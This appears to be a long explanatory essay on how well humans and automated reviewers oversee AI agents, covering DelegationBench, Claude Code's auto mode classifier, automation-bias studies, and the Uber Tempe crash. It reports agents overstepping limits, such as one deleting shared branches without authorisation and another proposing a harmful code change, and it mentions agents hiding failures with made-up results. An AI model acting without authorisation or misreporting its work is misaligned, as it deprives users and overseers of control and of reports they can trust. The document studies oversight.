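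An agent may judge that it should ask a person and then act without asking. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios, such as a request to clean up a downloads folder. The models first judged a proposed action, then faced the same situations with tools they could use. Every model chose to ask less often when acting than when judging, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the drop may be harmless, because the second test did not show the proposed action and a model could choose a milder one. Still, a designer who tests an agent by asking what it would do could badly overestimate how often it will check with the user.

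The same study tested whether models respond to the size of the loss, by changing one feature of a scenario at a time. Making an action irreversible lowered the models' rate of acting by 17 to 63 percentage points. Raising the stakes changed it by 0 to 65 points. The model that agreed most often with human judges did not react to the stakes at all, so it cannot have been weighing L. These figures are rough, since over half of the paired scenarios for stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way, and the judges were three students who often disagreed. But three of the models followed written rules almost perfectly when Pochampally provided them, which gives designers a good reason to spell out which actions need permission.

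Unfamiliar cases are harder, because written rules may not cover them and past experience gives no reliable estimate of p. A machine trained only on digits may classify a handwritten Z as a 2 with high confidence. Sometimes the person also has information that the machine lacks, as the doctor did in the blood transfusion example. Mozannar and Sontag say the hard task is to identify when to defer without access to that information.

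The last estimate, d, varies between people and between questions. A developer who knows a programming language well may catch a bad command that another would approve. The form of the question probably matters too. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of single permission requests. People may reject a safe plan as a matter of taste, so these are not catch rates. Still, the gap suggests that a single value of d for each user would be too crude.

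### Claude Code's auto mode

Many of these difficulties arise because the agent judges its own actions, or because a person has to judge too many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that gives most of the judging to a separate automated check. The agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect those changes later in the version history. A second language model reviews nearly every other action before it happens.

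This reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. It checks whether the user authorised an action, a stricter test than whether the action would serve the user's goal. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code), and the agent started deleting branches from the shared server. Auto mode is meant to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

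When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent learns why and first looks for a safer way to do the task without asking the user. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session. The user therefore gets few questions, mostly after the agent has repeatedly tried things it should not.

The check first runs a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flags. Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. The quick filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% and missed 17%, though with only 52 cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.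 Anthropic accepted more missed overreaching actions in exchange for far fewer needless interruptions.

Such a check is attractive despite its misses because it costs less than any human reviewer. By the formula, if it catches 83% of harmful actions and costs one cent per use, reviewing an action that could lose 5,000 dollars pays for itself whenever the chance of harm is above about 1 in 415,000. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. The user could have settled that with one answer, so a prompt might have helped in these cases.

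Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, except for users who had already chosen another setting. It remained optional for large organisations and for developers using Anthropic's API, though Anthropic planned to make it the default for them too. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans.

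Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission prompts, but concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully read every prompt. In both of its posts, it advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

The arithmetic supports that advice only if the reviewer catches enough of the failures that the automated check misses. Suppose a change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million-dollar failure, and the automated check misses 17% of such failures. The remaining expected loss is $170. A reviewer who catches 90% of what the check missed reduces that loss by $153, so half an hour of an engineer's time at $50 is well spent. If the reviewer catches only 5%, the review reduces the loss by $8.50, which is less than it costs.

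## How often do people catch an agent's mistakes?

The value of asking a human overseer depends heavily on d, the chance that they will catch a harmful action when asked. Researchers estimate d by having an automated system give wrong advice or propose something dangerous, then counting how many people object. The results vary widely with the task, the person and the kind of mistake, but participants often let through errors they had the means to catch.

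### A simulated flight

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in which people performed a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, while others did the monitoring themselves. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who had it did worse at monitoring than those who did not. They made errors of omission, missing events that the computer did not flag, and errors of commission, following recommendations that contradicted both their training and other instruments that were always right.

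Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for further evidence or to think carefully about all the evidence they have. *Black Box Warning*, a later article about language models in medicine, quotes this explanation.

The result depends on the comparison with the group that had no computer. People also miss things when they work unaided, so counting errors only among people with an aid cannot show that the aid caused them. Several newer experiments with AI have no unaided group, which makes them harder to interpret.

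### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had only simulated one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

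| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

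The gap between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the benefit of right ones. If the very experienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the images correctly without a suggestion, for example, then a right suggestion added about 17 percentage points and a wrong one took away about 20. The true split is unknown because nobody in the experiment read the images unaided.

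In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that no patient depended on the readings. The high error rate could have led the radiologists to catch a larger or smaller share of the errors than they would at work. It gave them more chances to become suspicious than they would get there, where a system may be right for weeks before it fails.

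A later study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), did include unaided readings. It tested 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They assessed 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The typical reader caught ten of these 14 cancers alone (71%), but only five or six with the AI (39%). Eye tracking showed that readers also fixated on slightly fewer points per second in these cases with the AI.

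In another 14 cases the AI raised a false alarm, and the share of these that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. This is odd if readers simply follow the AI, because it had flagged these cases as suspicious. The fixed order of the two rounds may explain the result. If readers were less inclined to call anything suspicious in the second round, they would have missed more cancers and also raised fewer false alarms. Starting half of the readers with the AI would have helped to rule this out. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports further limits, including that the readers had little previous experience of working with AI.

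False alarms seem to mislead beginners most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there. Inexperienced readers judged these scans free of aneurysms in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. The figures were 60% and 47% for moderately experienced readers, and 63% both times for very experienced readers.

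A plausible reason is that a false alarm marks a specific spot, which an expert can examine and dismiss. When the AI misses a cancer, the expert has to search the whole image without its help. An approval prompt is more like a false alarm because it shows the overseer exactly what to check. Approving agents' actions should therefore be one of the easier forms of oversight, at least for someone who can understand the command.

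### Doctors and a chatbot's advice

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which takes longer to check than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they chose. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

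Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received the flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Doctors with unaltered advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed advice.

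These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases with errors. But every doctor had access to advice, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice was worse than none. Sánchez points out that it also cannot show whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

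A better model than ChatGPT-4o, which is now old, would not have changed this result much, because the researchers supplied the errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) used a similar design with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a colour-coded accuracy rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which suggests that doctors with a newer model still needed help to spot its errors. The study does not show how much of the lost accuracy the ratings restored, because no group received error-free advice.

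Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice worsened their diagnoses to a similar extent under either label. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to take advice when unsure, rather than a specific trust in machines.

Catch rates in ordinary practice can also be higher than these experiments suggest. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in only a quarter of the cases. Even so, one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs.

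### One dangerous command among the prompts

The catch rates in the earlier worked example come from an experiment on approval prompts that Anthropic published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

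Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). With this many testers, chance is unlikely to have moved their refusal rate by more than about two percentage points.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused six that the check allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and both let 110 through. People caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. Requiring every command to pass both the check and the tester would have added almost nothing in this experiment, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

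Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue may well be the cause of the decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare different people, and those who had worked through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in the later group.

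Anthropic's usage data are weaker evidence of the same habit of approving. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but attentive users could also have a high approval rate. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a user who caught every harmful prompt and refused nothing else would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they are willing to say no when they have read something and have an opinion about it.

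Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 62% had at some time used the mode that skips all permission checks or told the program to stop prompting them about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, so users in those sessions had no prompts at which to catch mistakes.

The experiment has several limits. Anthropic sells the product and reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, so it had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It also designed the comparison and published the results itself. The testers worked in a test environment, where a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, so they had very little of the vulnerability that trust requires under Lee and See's definition. A developer whose own database was at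 stake might read more closely.

On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often subtler. The testers also knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which of these influences is stronger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate for any particular team, though only a very large correction would raise it to 89%.

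A more basic gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often safe commands were wrongly refused in this experiment. Without those false-alarm rates, the catch rates can't show how well the person or the check tells safe commands from dangerous ones, because an overseer who refused everything would also catch every dangerous command. For the check, the closest available figure is the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's earlier test on its employees' agents, but the check also missed a larger share of harmful actions in that test than it did here.

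Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These were real projects, which addresses one objection to the experiment. But users had chosen their own mode, and the two groups may have given their agents different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are weak evidence of how common such harm is overall.

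### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

A person who watches an agent browse the web has a different job, because the website may be designed to mislead them both. Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box consenting to share personal data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. They first tested six agents without supervision. Then 22 people each did the tasks on eight of the sites alone and oversaw Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on the other eight.

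The overseers watched recordings of Operator. They could pause a recording, let it play to signal approval, or skip the rest to signal disagreement. People avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent, averaged over the 16 tasks. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so each task's result is very uncertain.

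Much of the improvement may be due to the agent rather than the people overseeing it. When the researchers tested Operator without supervision, it avoided the dark pattern on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. With people overseeing it, avoidance was between 91% and 100% on those 11 sites. People were less reliable on the five sites where Operator had asked for a decision, with avoidance ranging from 25% to 82% and averaging 54%.

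That 54% was still better than the 33% people achieved alone on the same five sites. Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution, since participants often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. The scoring favours this strategy because abandoning a task counts as avoiding the manipulation. A person who abandoned every task would have had a perfect score without buying anything.

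Overseers also noticed manipulation less often, reporting that they saw none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the item the agent picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." People may approve an agent's choice without looking through the page, which they would have to do to choose an item themselves.

### Breast screening in Sweden

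The most encouraging evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software first scored each mammogram to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

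According to Sánchez's summary of the results, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and had 44% less reading to do. To check whether other cancers were being missed, the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. The final results, published in 2026, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This showed that the new procedure was no worse by the trial's standard, but not that it was better. The new procedure detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard one, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers found would never have caused harm.

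MASAI is much stronger evidence than the laboratory studies about what happens at work, because cancers appeared at their natural rate, the decisions affected real patients, and the trial included enough women to detect modest differences. It shows that radiologists can work with an imperfect system without the sharp drop in accuracy that Dratsch and colleagues observed. However, it does not isolate what the radiologists contributed, because it had no group in which the software decided alone.

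In at least one clear case, a person stopped an agent from causing harm. In July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent proposed a harmful change to an open-source software project, and the project's maintainer refused it.

### Better than the person, or better than both?

MASAI compared radiologists who used AI software with radiologists who did not, which is the comparison a hospital needs when deciding whether to buy the software. To decide whether it still needs a radiologist, the hospital would have to compare radiologists using the software with the software alone. Radiologists can do better with the software than without it and still do no better than the software alone.

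In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied both tests to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the experiments yielded 370 comparisons. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores), with a correction for small samples.

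People working with AI did better than people working alone (average g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (average g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Judged only by the performance the experiments measured, letting the stronger of the two work alone would have been better on average.

One experiment shows that an AI can improve people's accuracy even when people using it are less accurate than the AI alone. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time when they saw the AI's predictions, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The same experiment also had people identify birds in photographs, using an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% of the time with the AI, which was better than either alone.

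The same pattern held across the collection. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an average g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's. This judgement mattered a great deal because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

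The kind of task also made a statistically significant difference. On tasks with a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, they did better on average (g = 0.19), but this gain was based on only 34 comparisons and could have been due to chance.

The second test is demanding and slightly unfair to the human-AI combination, because it compares the combination with whichever of the two scored higher alone. When the person and the AI are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck. This could make a small shortfall look larger, but it hardly explains cases in which the AI was far ahead. The experiments also varied so much that the average predicts little about any particular system. The analysis left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where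 working together might help most.

Most of the experiments predate today's language models, which might work better with people. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. In October 2026 its collection held 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons. As in the earlier analysis, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual numbers may contain errors. The agreement with the earlier, manual analysis is some reassurance.

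The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because for the other 91%, researchers did not report how the AI performed alone. Most research on people working with generative AI therefore cannot show whether the person improved on the AI's performance.

One trial that did measure the AI alone involved 50 doctors and GPT-4, a model from 2023. According to Sánchez, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult written cases, and doctors without it had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access would have done much better if they had copied its answers. Nobody measured why they didn't benefit more, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Underreliance can evidently be as harmful as the overreliance that most of these experiments were designed to find.

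### When a person improves the result

A little arithmetic shows why the same overseer can help a weak agent and harm a strong one. Let a be the share of the agent's answers that are right, and let d be the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. Let f be the share of its right answers that the person wrongly changes. The two together are then right with a frequency of

a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × d

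and the person improves on the agent only when

(1 − a) × d > a × f

Suppose a person reviewing an agent's answers wrongly changes 5% of the right ones. If the agent is right 73% of the time, as in the hotel and bird tasks, the person introduces about 37 errors per 1,000 answers. The agent made 270 errors, so correcting about 14% of them offsets the new ones. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the same person introduces about 50 errors and has only ten to correct, so the results get worse even if the person corrects all ten.

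This calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, which is reasonable for a quiz about birds but not for an agent with access to a company's files. Refusing a safe command may waste a minute, while approving a harmful one may destroy a week of work. An overseer who lowers the share of right decisions can still be worth having if the rare catches prevent enough harm, so the negative averages in the meta-analyses are not enough reason to remove approval prompts. Those averages also measure only performance, not the consent or responsibility that a person may be there to provide.

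By this arithmetic, it is worth looking for ways to raise d without raising f, which mostly means making good checks easy to do. Sánchez proposes that ease of checking may explain why AI helped doctors to find tumours but not to reason about difficult cases. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the spot, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, asking a person to approve the deletion of a named folder is reasonable, because the person can open the folder and look. Asking them to approve running a 300-line program is a poor use of human review, since checking the program could take as long as writing it.

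Another option is to divide the task between the person and the AI, so that they don't both make the same decision. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the task in advance. Their results were slightly positive on average, but three experiments are far too few to be conclusive. In the 2026 update, combinations with some division of labour came closer to beating the better of the two working alone than combinations without it. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the studies differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause. MASAI fits the pattern, since the software helped determine where radiologists spent their time and the radiologists did the final reading.

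## What happens to attention and skill when automation usually works?

An overseer's chance of catching a mistake can change over months of working with the same agent. If the agent nearly always gets things right, the overseer sees few failures and has little reason to do the work by hand. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that this leaves people least prepared when their help is most needed. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

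### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with very few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Such skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. This operator will also find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last adjustment. Because people take over when something is already wrong, they need more skill than usual.

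It also requires knowledge, which people retain by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over gets no such preparation and can act only on the little they know.

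Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging which of its decisions are wrong.

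Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

A developer who uses a coding agent could end up in the same position. Suppose an agent has handled every change to a company's database for a year, and then a change fails halfway and the agent cannot repair it. The developer must take over while customers wait for the site to come back, but has not done this work for a year and does not know what state the database is in.

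### Attention when failures are rare

In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants in a flight simulation did two tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine readings, and they had to step in when the system missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures well.

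This suggests that complacency is partly a choice about where to look. Busy people shift their attention away from whatever seems steady, which is often sensible. People who delegate work to an agent so they can do something else are normally busy in this way.

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found a related effect without automation. People searching cluttered images for tools missed a much larger share of them when tools were rare. Later experiments by Wolfe and others indicated that people could still see the rare targets about as well, but needed more evidence before reporting one. In the earlier arithmetic, both d (the share of mistakes a person catches) and f (the share of right answers the person wrongly changes) fall.

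Approval prompts resemble these rare-target searches because nearly all the prompts are harmless. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused less often as a session went on, as one would expect from both lines of research.

### Situation awareness and skill

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, which then stopped working. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide without it, and those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Researchers call this difficulty in taking over from failed automation the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. If they are right, telling an overseer to concentrate will not fully solve the problem.

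The evidence on lost skill is newer and less certain. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of patients afterwards.

This was an observational study that did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI or patients to be examined without it, so something else may explain the change. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from the earlier ones, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill but got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, a habit that could disappear after a few days without the AI. The result also covers only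 examinations done without the AI, so it does not show that patients were worse off overall.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a trained Uber operator, was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

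| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle; the car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
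| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognises that she is in the car's path and that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
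| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

The car braked only 0.7 seconds after the impact, when Vasquez pressed the pedal.

The software detected Herzberg early but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

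Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. When a situation required hard braking, the software paused to check the hazard and give the operator time to act, but it did not tell the operator that it was pausing. If a crash was still unavoidable after the pause, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. Uber had left the operator the hardest cases, as Bainbridge predicted, with almost no warning.

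The NTSB found that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Herzberg was in view when the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time.

Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car later crashed, about 23 minutes before the crash. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Records showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

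The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency. That may be right, since the operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. But the programme was already playing before the car reached a public road, so she seems to have decided in advance that the car did not need constant watching, rather than gradually losing attention as the vigilance research describes. Breaks would have done little to prevent such a decision, but checks on operators might have.

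The log also shows that she could respond quickly to a warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. A routine handover is easier than an emergency, but three seconds' warning would have helped her far more than the fifth of a second she got.

### The company's choices

Uber had removed several protections that did not depend on one person's attention. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars.

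Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on, varying Herzberg's movements slightly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but in independent tests on a closed course, the same model also avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed substantially.

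Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors seldom reviewed the footage unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The company knew that operators used their phones, but still relied on a single operator to keep watching the road. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

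The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### The criminal case

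In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (WAMC, 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the prosecutor's office did not explain its decision. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, 2023).

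Vasquez's lawyers said she was looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while "The Voice" played, not watching the programme, according to Fox News. Vasquez had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data did not support this. She was looking away from the road in all of these accounts, but if the lawyers were right, the distraction came from her job, which would make Uber's decision to have one person do everything look worse.

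### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and add a conjecture about training. They claim that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight requires. A person who delegates hard tasks has fewer chances to look for evidence, question an answer or learn about the work. Beginners may never gain the expertise needed to notice an agent's mistakes.

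The claim that people lose attention and skill when automation usually works is supported by research on automation, early studies of people using AI, and developers' own reports of losing concentration. The research on automation is the strongest evidence. Developers' complaints that approving prompts is dull are believable, but they don't measure how many more errors get through. A study that found reduced brain connectivity while people wrote essays with a language model is even less direct evidence, because a brain that does less while a tool helps has not necessarily lost the ability to work without it. None of these studies followed people overseeing agents for months and measured what share of errors they caught.

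Developers commonly train language models on people's reactions, and often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. A tired overseer may approve a plan because its explanation reads smoothly. If developers count such approvals as successes, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers would then be less likely to check carefully, and their next approvals would be even less informative. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval stops being a good sign that an action was correct.

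Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop, and the evidence covers only parts of it. They cite findings that people prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily, and that agents sometimes hide failures by making up results or files. Neither finding shows that approvals from tired overseers have made any agent harder to oversee.

The conjecture also assumes that tired people still refuse plans that look awkward while accepting wrong ones that read well. Someone who approves everything rewards every kind of plan equally, which makes the data useless but does not train the agent to favour smooth explanations. The assumption is plausible, and a company could test it by giving fresh and tired reviewers the same plans in plain and polished versions.

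### Objections and replies

Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt.

This shows that the comparison with search engines is weak, but it doesn't show that the effects are large. Jamieson and Skraaning's study of nuclear power operators gives the objection some support, at least for trained crews.

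Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will be enough. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom read them closely, and that no display relieves the fatigue of a long session. The Tempe crash suggests a different kind of tool. Volvo's automatic braking might have saved Herzberg's life while Vasquez was looking at her phone, even though it would not have helped Vasquez understand anything.

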